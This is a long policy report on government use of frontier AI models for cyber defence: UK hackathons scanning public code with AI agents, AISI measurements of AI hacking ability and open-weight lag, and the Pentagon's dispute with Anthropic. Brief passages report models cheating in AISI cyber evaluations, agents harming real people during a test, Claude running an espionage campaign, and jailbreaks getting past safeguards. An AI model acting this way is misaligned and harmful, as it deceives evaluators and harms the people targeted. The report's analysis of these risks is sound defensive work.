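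These are statements of intent, and a department could not rely on any of them in a dispute. None sets a date by which a public body gets a new model or entitles the government to notice before a developer changes or withdraws one. The government promises little in return and does not undertake to buy anything. Under the Google DeepMind agreement, taking part will neither help nor harm the company in future tenders. Rivals may doubt that, because the same agreement allows Google DeepMind to lend engineers to departments, and a supplier whose engineers have worked inside a department knows a good deal about its needs before a tender opens. Google's cloud business had also agreed in July 2025 to help create a cyber security platform for the whole of government.

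### A month of hackathons

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), a partnership between the NCSC and the technology department, organised the trial. Teams met in person once a week and worked with specialists from AISI and the NCSC. GC3 gave them access to models and let them create their own tools. Each week they built on whatever had worked best so far. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) reported the results in the trade press on 15 June.

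The teams scanned only public repositories, which are online stores of a project's code. British policy is to publish new government code unless there is a specific reason not to. This lets departments reuse each other's work but also lets attackers read the code. The policy made the trial easier, because departments had vetted the code before publishing it and could send it to a model provider with little further review.

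The UK government's case study describes three ways of working.

One team built a chain of six AI agents. The first sorted the possible flaws, and the later ones validated, audited, traced, judged and summarised them, each challenging the work of the one before. This is a sensible precaution, since a model asked to find flaws will often report one even when none exists. In one case, an agent lowered a finding's rating after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. A person still decided what to escalate, checked every line and dealt with the false alarms.

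Another team began with conventional scanners, which search code for forgotten passwords, outdated components and known risky patterns. The scanners produced a ranked list of leads, which a model followed up by checking the source code against standard catalogues of software weaknesses. Further agents then tried to work out whether an attacker could combine several small flaws to attack the service, and a final stage checked which findings were valid. The scanners are cheap and predictable but cannot detect how one part of a service relies on another, so the team gave that work to the model.

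A third department had already audited hundreds of its services and wanted to make the method repeatable. It wrote five sets of instructions, called Claude Skills, which a Claude model can load when needed. Different staff could then run the same audit on different repositories and get comparable results. This matters more in government than in a specialist security firm, because many departments have nobody who could design such an audit.

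GC3 did not publish how many findings came from each approach, so there is no way to tell which was best. Even with those counts, the approaches would be hard to compare, because the teams copied from one another as they worked.

### 407 findings for £13,000

The teams reported 407 findings. The critical ones included weaknesses that could have let an outsider get past a login, read data or run their own code. One of these was in the automation around a repository that supports a major digital service. An outsider could have used it to make the system run commands and perhaps reveal credentials. Departments fixed all the critical weaknesses, and the government saw no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

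That is a much better repair record than Anthropic's open-source scan had in May, when maintainers had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws. The comparison is slightly biased in the government's favour because it covers only the critical findings, and GC3 didn't say how many of those there were. Departments also patched high-risk issues that they judged exploitable. It is less clear what happened to the other issues, though some needed no repair because existing controls already covered them.

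The models cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 per finding. This covers only tokens, not the time of the participants, the specialists from AISI and the NCSC, or everyone who later checked and repaired the code. If, for illustration, each of the nine organisations sent three people to four day-long sessions, and a day of each person's time cost £400, those 108 days would add £43,200. The cost would then be about £138 per finding, before any repairs.

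The figure of 407 is also an uncertain count of new findings, because it includes weaknesses that departments already understood and GC3 did not separate these from the new ones. If half were new, the token cost per new finding would be £64 rather than £32. Even so, the sums are small enough that the price of using a model is unlikely to stop a department from scanning its code.

A bigger problem is that the trial had no comparison group. To know what frontier models added, GC3 would have needed to give the same repositories to conventional scanners alone, to an older model and to human reviewers with the same number of hours. The team that started with scanners could have come close to such a test by counting how many of its confirmed findings were missing from the scanners' original list, but the results don't include that count. The government reports that models traced flaws from one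 service to another, which conventional scanners cannot do, so some findings probably needed a model, though not necessarily a new one.

### Whether the newest model mattered

GC3 concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how the teams used it. The case study cites AISI research for the view that many frontier and near-frontier models scan code about equally well when the tools and tasks are well designed, and reports that the trial supported this. The best results came when people who knew the system broke the problem down and gave the model a narrow job within a larger process.

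If that is right, the case for early access is much weaker, at least for this kind of work. A department that already has a good near-frontier model should lose little by getting the newest one three months late. It would lose more by going those three months without a working process for scanning its code. Aisle's results on curl, where a combination of models did better than Mythos Preview, support the same conclusion.

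However, the trial is weak evidence for such a general claim. GC3 did not publish results by model or list the models the teams used, so "borne out here" seems to be the organisers' impression rather than a measurement. The claim is also about scanning code, and Anthropic found a larger gap between its restricted and general models on the separate task of proving that a flaw is exploitable. Even if near-frontier models are good enough in mid-2026, it does not follow that a department could have managed with the models of 2024.

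The teams in the trial also had AISI and NCSC specialists to design the process. A better model may need less of this help, in which case a small agency without such experts would gain more from the newest model than these teams did. This is speculation, but GC3 could test it by giving the newest model to a department without specialist help.

The other obstacle was staff time. Agents found possible flaws far faster than staff could check them, and staff then had to patch the real ones. If a team can check 20 findings a week and its model produces 100, a new model that produces 150 is no help and may be a nuisance, but one that produces 30, nearly all of them real and correctly ranked by importance, would help a great deal. Fewer false alarms and better ranking therefore seem to me a better argument for newer models in this setting than more findings, but the trial's results don't include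 the false-alarm rates needed to judge it.

Departments have good reason to scan their published code soon with whatever model they have, because attackers can scan it without permission using any model, including an open-weight one. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, closed some of its repositories, but closing a repository does not fix the code or remove the copies people have already made. OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* (2026) describes later guidance from the Government Digital Service that still keeps public-sector code open by default.

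GC3 planned to add private code, more departments and more models in a second phase. Departments have not vetted their private code for outsiders, so they must decide what a developer may see and how long it may keep the records. A department could have a new model on launch day and still wait weeks for that decision.

### From 407 findings to 1,352

Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament on 12 October that two pilots had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 repositories across 18 departments, or about two and a half per repository. The total probably includes the first pilot's 407, which would leave 945 for the second. Narayan said the pilots had also helped organisations detect advanced threats, but gave no details.

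*Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a Cabinet Office press release from the same day, refers more cautiously to over a thousand "potential" vulnerabilities. A potential vulnerability may turn out to be harmless, and "addressing" one can mean confirming that another control already covers it. The 1,352 are therefore best understood as reports that somebody dealt with, an unknown share of which described flaws attackers could have used.

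The number attracted more attention in December, when The i Paper's *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (2026) presented it as a revelation. *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) names the programme as Project Dromos and reports that departments had fixed all the critical flaws. The government has still not broken the total down by severity or department. It is spending another £24 million to extend the work to more systems, especially high-risk ones. At £32 each, that would pay for about 750,000 findings, so most of the money is presumably for staff, tools and repairs.

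Many flaws in UK government code remain to be found. *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* (Lojo, 2026) reported in November that a single researcher had found more than 100 serious flaws. Either the pilots had already scanned that code and missed a lot, or their coverage was still too narrow.

Narayan's October statement also described the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs the taskforce, which reports directly to the prime minister and covers the benefits of AI as well as its risks. Separately, the NCSC, AISI and the digital department are planning how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. Woollacott reports that Narayan called a major attack on Britain, similar to the recent breach of Australian healthcare systems, "likely, if not inevitable".

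In late November an attack affected the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and officials took systems offline as a precaution. There were signs that the attackers may have used AI tools, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, ordered a review of the government's cyber defences. Scanning code could have helped only if the attackers had used a flaw in the department's software rather than, say, a stolen password.

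The national shield that Jarvis proposed has been slower to appear. He had promised a National Cyber Action Plan for the summer, but in October Narayan still called it "upcoming". Project Dromos uses AI to find flaws, but according to the published account of its first phase, people still checked the important findings and managed the repairs. On 1 December, after two models had solved AISI's hardest hacking exercise, the NCSC urged organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Departments that review each patch by hand would have to automate much of that work to patch that quickly.

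## How long a head start lasts: measurements by the UK AI Security Institute

Since 2023, AISI has measured how well AI models can attack computer systems, using several hacking exercises that include the one behind the NCSC's December warning. Its results are the best public evidence on how fast frontier models improve and how long attackers must wait before they can download a similar model and run it without safeguards. A government that gets a frontier model late loses part of that time.

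### Timed tasks

AISI's narrow tasks each test a specific skill, such as breaking into a flawed website or working out what a program does without its source code. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how the institute turns the results into a measure of progress. AISI first assigns each task the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculates how long a task can be before the model's success rate drops below 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

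In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the tasks models can handle had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025 it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. At the newer rate, models can handle tasks nearly six times as long after a year, compared with nearly three times as long at the earlier rate.

The estimate is based on only a few models, but it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them is left out. Other groups' data give similar figures. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering from tests by METR, a research non-profit. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 for hacking tasks, from a Lyptus Research study involving ten professional security experts.

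Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend. AISI couldn't say by how much, because it had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

The 4.7-month figure also depends on AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, which it set to compare old and new models fairly. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July, reports that raising the limit to 50 million increased the task length that the best models could handle from roughly two hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend over the past year became about 60% steeper. If that ratio also held for the period since late 2024, the doubling time would be about three months. A well-funded attacker has no reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens, so the higher limit is probably more realistic.

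### Simulated networks

AISI also builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, for models to attack from start to finish. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the first two, which simulate a 32-step attack on a company network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In the company network, called The Last Ones, the model starts with a foothold and moves through about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert around 20 hours.

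In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. A later version of the same model finished it in six of ten attempts and was also the first to complete the industrial attack. An institute that tests a model once before launch may therefore be testing a weaker version than users eventually get.

The Last Ones contains a deliberate route for an attacker to find. AISI's newest and hardest range, Zero Energy, has no such route and has stronger security controls, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished,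 while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for this test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. An alert team could notice an intruder in fifteen hours, so the lack of defenders is probably the biggest difference between Zero Energy and a well-run company. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real systems, in which GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

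In July AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. In August it disclosed that agents with internet access had acted against real people during a test, and it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Early access to a model is of little use to AISI while it cannot test the model. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume.

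### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave AISI's first estimate of the open-weight lag in July 2026. It compared two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. Each model got five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, ranging from problems for a technically trained beginner to ones that require ten years' experience. Each also attacked The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per run. For each Chinese model, AISI then found the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between their releases.

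GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. On the narrow tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimated an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

DeepSeek V4-Pro fits this range less well. It was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but on the network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading models for hacking even when it was new.

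AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it covers few ranges. AISI also made no special effort to maximise the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be somewhat shorter. The token limit does not seem to have distorted the narrow-task result, since the same closed models were the closest match when AISI allowed 50 million tokens on a larger set of tasks. More importantly, AISI warned that the same lag might not apply to the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

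That warning was justified. In the same month, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with the best American models. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. The evaluators also gave it 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It turned none of them into an attack that could run arbitrary code, while the best models did so for 20 on average. An open-weight model can therefore be close behind the best models on general hacking tasks but much further behind at writing exploits.

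The next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better. Moonshot released it in October and its weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the lag "has broadly held". *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. With so few attempts, the two are effectively level. Neither broke into Zero Energy. Kimi's successful attacks cost about $42 each, and it refused none of AISI's tasks. The NCSC thinks open-weight models will probably reach the level of today's best closed ones in 2027.

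### The margin left to a defender

These lags make a rough calculation possible. For a given flaw, the margin left to a defender is

M = L − d − f − p

Here L is the lead over attackers (the time between a new model's release and the day attackers have an equivalent), d is the delay before the defender gets access, f is the time needed to find the flaw, and p is the time needed to patch it. If M is positive, the patch is in place before attackers have the equivalent model. If M is negative, the system is exposed for that long.

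The table uses AISI's 4 and 7 months for L. The one month to find a flaw and the two or five months to patch it are assumptions. The 18-day delay is roughly how long the June 2026 export order interrupted access to Anthropic's newest models. Margins are in 30-day months.

| Access delay (d) | L = 4, patch in 2 | L = 7, patch in 2 | L = 4, patch in 5 | L = 7, patch in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 |
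| 18 days | 0.4 | 3.4 | −2.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 month | 0.0 | 3.0 | −3.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 months | −2.0 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −2.0 |

Eighteen days is 0.6 months, which is 15% of a four-month lead and about 9% of a seven-month one. But a defender who has a four-month lead and takes two months to patch starts with only one month to spare, so 18 days uses up 60% of that margin.

An 18-day delay doesn't turn a positive margin negative in any of the four columns, but a three-month delay does in two. For the slow patcher with a four-month lead, the margin is negative even with access on launch day. Cutting its patching time from five months to two would gain three months, five times as much as avoiding the 18-day delay. Five months is not an extreme assumption, since many of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by May still had no known fix in November.

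### Where the calculation can go wrong

The weakest input is L, because some attackers use commercial closed models instead of waiting for an open-weight one. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites Anthropic's report of a large espionage campaign in late 2025 that Claude, Anthropic's own AI, conducted almost entirely. (Booz Allen sells cyber services and has an interest in the threat, but the report is Anthropic's.) Safeguards have improved since then but are still unreliable. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol only 59%. If an attacker gets past the safeguards in the first week, L is close to zero and M is negative, however quickly the defender gets access.

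Other attackers are slower, which makes L longer than AISI's figure. A criminal group, for example, may need months to build working tools around a model it has downloaded. So the 4 to 7 months apply best to competent attackers who cannot get round a closed model's safeguards but are ready to use an open-weight model as soon as it appears.

Test scores overstate the danger to real networks when nobody is defending the range or the model cheats, and understate it when the token limit is low or the software around the model is simple. These errors affect the lag less than the scores, because both models take the same test and some of the error cancels out. The error does not cancel where open-weight models are weak at one particular skill. Going by Kimi K3's results, the lead on browser exploits in the summer of 2026 was probably longer than the lead on finding flaws.

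The formula also treats finding and patching as a single sequence, but real teams fix flaws one at a time. While they wait for a new model, they will find many of the same flaws with an older one. The full delay d therefore applies only to flaws that older models cannot find, and nobody has measured what share of the total those are.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

A government that loses a closed model could switch to an open-weight one. Nobody can withdraw a copy the government has already downloaded, and it can run that copy on its own machines, so no record of its unrepaired flaws goes to a developer. Open-weight models also cost less to run. AISI put the cost of a full run on The Last Ones at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Hugging Face's staff turned to GLM-5.2 during the break-in at their company, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight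 AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a model that is 4 to 7 months behind can handle tasks between about a third and just over half as long as the newest one can. That may be good enough for scanning code, where the British trial's organisers thought the choice of model mattered less than how teams used it.

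An open-weight model is less likely to be good enough to prove which flaws an intruder could exploit. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing its weights. This was responsible, but some defenders need that ability.

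There are practical obstacles too. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. A ministry can buy or rent the hardware for this, but a town council probably can't. TechInformed reports that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, which a department's lawyers would need to read before an emergency. The strongest open-weight models AISI has tested are also Chinese. Running one offline stops it from sending data abroad, but a department would still have to consider whether someone had trained it to overlook certain flaws or to suggest weak patches. Human review of each patch would guard against weak patches better than against overlooked flaws.

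Attackers can download the same model, so a defender that relies on it has no head start. The defender still has its knowledge of its own systems and its right to change the code. This is a reasonable position for an interruption of a few weeks, since most agencies already have known flaws to fix. But an agency that starts buying hardware and seeking approvals on the day it loses access could easily need more than 18 days, so the fallback has to be running beforehand.

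## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and its effect on US cyber agencies

On 27 February 2026, less than six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. The order arose from a dispute about surveillance and weapons. Neither side objected to using AI for cyber defence, but the dispute complicated American agencies' access to Mythos that spring.

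### The two limits Anthropic kept

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute that followed. In it, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic, but the two sides did not contest most of the facts.

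Anthropic's terms for the military already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human making the decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

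Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, objected to a supplier having any say in how the military used what it bought. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's clause. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

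Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump issued his order, which gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase out Claude. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

### What the designation does, and whom it binds

Hegseth's announcement went much further than the law allowed. On 3 March he made the formal designation under two statutes that cover only procurement.

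Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 to stop adversaries from sabotaging military computer systems through suppliers. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, weapons or commanding troops. The exclusion extends to subcontractors but not to equipment that a contractor buys incidentally. A defence company could therefore lose the right to build Claude into a command system but still use it for payroll.

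The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains. It allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on Pentagon work. Hegseth's designation under either statute applies only to his own department's procurement, so it does not bind CISA, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security.

| Measure | Whom it was meant to bind | Position in late November 2026 |
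|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to stop using Anthropic | All federal agencies | Lin ruled it unlawful for agencies to carry out |
| Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic | Every company that sells to the military | Lin ruled it unlawful; the government conceded it had no statutory basis |
| Designation under § 3252 | Suppliers of the Pentagon's national security systems | Lin ruled it unlawful |
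| Designation under § 4713 | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it | In force after an appeal court upheld it |

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington on 9 March because different courts had jurisdiction over the two designations. Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled against the government, finding that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the decision. Michael was also negotiating the contract. The day after the designation, he told Amodei in an email about the latest draft, "I think we are very close here."

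The government first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. When Anthropic showed that it had no access to models running on Pentagon systems, the government argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version.

The D.C. Circuit, the appeal court in Washington, was more deferential and refused on 8 April to suspend the § 4713 designation. According to Clearinghouse's litigation database entry, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with military procurement during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's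 design" to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised.

The courts applied different statutes, but they also disagreed about what makes a supplier dangerous. Lin considered openly insisting on contract terms to be the opposite of covert sabotage. The D.C. Circuit majority thought a company with strong views about proper use might build them into its product. The majority's reasoning is hard to limit to Anthropic, since every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests.

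Critics object to the majority's reading of the law. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, even though Congress's own words showed which threats it had in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors no longer know what could count as a supply-chain risk.

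On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court takes the case, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, while civilian agencies can still buy it and have been able to get a discount since October.

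### Who had Mythos in the spring

The designation does not explain which agencies got Mythos Preview. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 19 April reported that the NSA was using the model despite being part of the Pentagon, and one source said that use was spreading within the Pentagon. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 21 April reported that CISA did not have it, although CISA is outside the Pentagon and Anthropic had briefed the agency on what the model could do. CAISI was reportedly already testing it.

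The government gave Lin no evidence to explain why it was working with a company it called an unacceptable risk. The NSA's use of Anthropic's models has two possible legal explanations. The Pentagon's removal order allowed 180 days, so Claude did not have to be removed until about the start of September. Anthropic also supplied Mythos to national security agencies free of charge, and a procurement law may not cover something the government hasn't bought.

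In June Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites a US official who said that Warner had misunderstood, and that NSA testers had been checking the security of internal networks. The testers had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, and they lost it in June because of the export order, which was unrelated to the designation.

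CISA's case is harder to explain. Its parent department had blocked Anthropic's tools after Trump's order, but Lin had suspended that order twelve days before Mythos Preview appeared. No court order or statute barred CISA from using the model in April, but it lacked political permission and perhaps staff. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) describes talks between the White House and Anthropic about using Mythos across the government. The talks were still unresolved weeks later. In June, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that agencies' technology chiefs still had no clear instructions on how to get the model or use it.

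CISA was also much weaker than a year earlier, for reasons unrelated to Anthropic. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that the agency had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, and traces the cuts to Trump's anger at a former CISA director who had vouched for the 2020 election. The White House wanted to cut up to 766 more jobs. CISA might therefore have been slow to get Mythos even if the Pentagon and Anthropic had been on good terms.

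CISA eventually got access to Mythos. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, reported on 17 June that the agency had had the full model for about a week but still had no clear rules for using it. Officials were by then considering a larger role for CISA, coordinating Mythos scans across federal networks, according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026). By July, CISA was scanning government code. CPO Magazine reports that the model was being used by CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which tests other agencies' defences, and cites a source who said the team had already found a "large number" of flaws. All these reports rely on anonymous sources, and The News International's *Why the US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) notes that nobody had confirmed how much code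 the agency had scanned.

CISA therefore waited about nine weeks from the model's announcement. If attackers are four months behind, a delay that long turns a one-month margin into a shortfall of just over a month for a defender who can patch in two months. If attackers are seven months behind, that defender still has a margin of nearly two months. The harm from the delay depends on what CISA would have done with the time, and an agency short of staff and instructions might have done little. But banks and power companies look to CISA for advice on which threats to deal with first, and for those nine weeks it had to advise them on Mythos without being able to try it.

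### Should a supplier set limits?

The Pentagon's case rests on accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain the military, but nobody elected Amodei. A commander also needs to know before an operation that a tool will work. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. If so, that was a bad arrangement, because an operation may not be able to wait for a call. But it would have applied only to exceptions, and Lin's order finds no evidence that Anthropic asked for any other role in operations.

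Part of Anthropic's case is that a developer knows where its model fails and may reasonably decline to supply it for a job it cannot do safely. This engineering argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance, where the worry is that Claude would be too effective. The argument against supplying it for surveillance is moral, that a company may refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong even if the law permits it. The phrase "all lawful uses" also gives a supplier less protection than it seems to, because the government's lawyers usually decide what is lawful.

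These positions are partly compatible, because a government can refuse to buy a product that comes with conditions and a company can refuse to sell without them. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose one. Ending the contract would have removed the supposed veto, since Anthropic's terms could not restrict a department that no longer used Claude. The Pentagon replied that Claude could still reach its systems through subcontractors, but Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules already deal with unwanted subcontractors. The objection to a supplier's veto was therefore a good reason to change suppliers, but a poor reason for the other actions Trump and Hegseth took.

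The Pentagon has not applied its principle consistently either, since it accepted similar limits in its contract with OpenAI. The difference may lie in how the limits are worded and who ultimately decides what they mean. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

### What each side could withhold

Anthropic had less power over the Pentagon than the word "veto" suggests. It cannot see what military users type into the special government version of Claude, and it cannot alter or switch off a copy already running on their systems. Its limits on military use were contract terms that it had no technical means to enforce. Its main power was that it could decline to supply a new model or renew the contract.

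Timely access to new models matters more in cyber defence than in most government work. A copy of Claude that summarises reports will be about as useful next year as it is now, but one that looks for software flaws falls behind within months as attackers get better models.

The fear of a tampered update is harder to dismiss, because a well-hidden behaviour could escape the tests that the Pentagon and its cloud providers run on each new version before using it. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier here than any other "black box" model. Better testing would address the danger for every supplier, including those that remain when one is excluded.

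The government could do far more harm to Anthropic. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred corporate customers asked whether it was still safe to work with the company. Hurel adds in her RUSI analysis that a company in this position has little leverage to refuse when officials ask for "voluntary" early access to its models. Trump said after the G7 summit in June that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, but the Pentagon kept defending the designation in court.

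### Several suppliers

The obvious remedy is to buy from more than one developer. US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in cyberspace, was already building systems that could switch between models. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* quotes the command's chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, who said it had to be ready even if its operators wanted "an open-source made-in-China model". He said the operators had what they needed for now. OpenAI and Google had also agreed to supply AI for classified work.

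Switching models is harder the more deeply an agency has built one into its work. Some federal offices blocked Claude within hours of Trump's order, and the Treasury removed it within a week. Staff who use a chatbot to draft letters can manage with another one. Companies that had built Claude into products for the government had more difficulty. Their trade associations told Lin's court of terminated contracts and "workflows thrown into disarray", and said some members would have to re-engineer their products. One Anthropic partner did move its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model, but the court's account includes no estimate of the cost of switching from either the partner or the associations.

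Systems like Cyber Command's remove only part of the work of switching models. A security team still has to check that its instructions work on the new model and measure how often it raises false alarms. The British department that wrote its code audits as Claude Skills would have to do this for all five sets. Security clearance can take even longer. Anthropic's took 18 months, while the Pentagon allowed six months for removing Claude, so a second supplier is useful in a dispute only if the government has already cleared it.

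Having a second supplier helps less while one model is clearly ahead. OpenAI soon offered federal defenders a rival model, but the NSA kept using Mythos even as the Pentagon, its parent department, argued in court that Anthropic could not be trusted. The NSA evidently did not consider the two models interchangeable. The British trial suggests that defenders lose little by using the second-best model to scan code. The loss is probably larger for the NSA's testers, who have to break into networks, because Mythos was furthest ahead at exploiting flaws.

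Such leads tend not to last. By the end of November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved AISI's hardest network exercise, which the older Mythos 5 had failed. An agency with both companies under contract could have switched between them as the lead changed, and would have been at a disadvantage for months rather than years. But this works only if enough developers are willing to sell to the government, and the trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process.

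## The US system of government access before release

While the Pentagon was trying to remove Claude from its systems, other parts of the US government were arranging to get access to new models before their public release. The system grew during 2026 through testing agreements in May, an executive order in June, an unpublished framework in August and an accord with company chiefs in September. All of it is formally voluntary. Critics say it works like a licensing system, and they mainly cite the launch of GPT-5.6 in June, when OpenAI at first gave access only to government-approved customers.

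### The testing agreements

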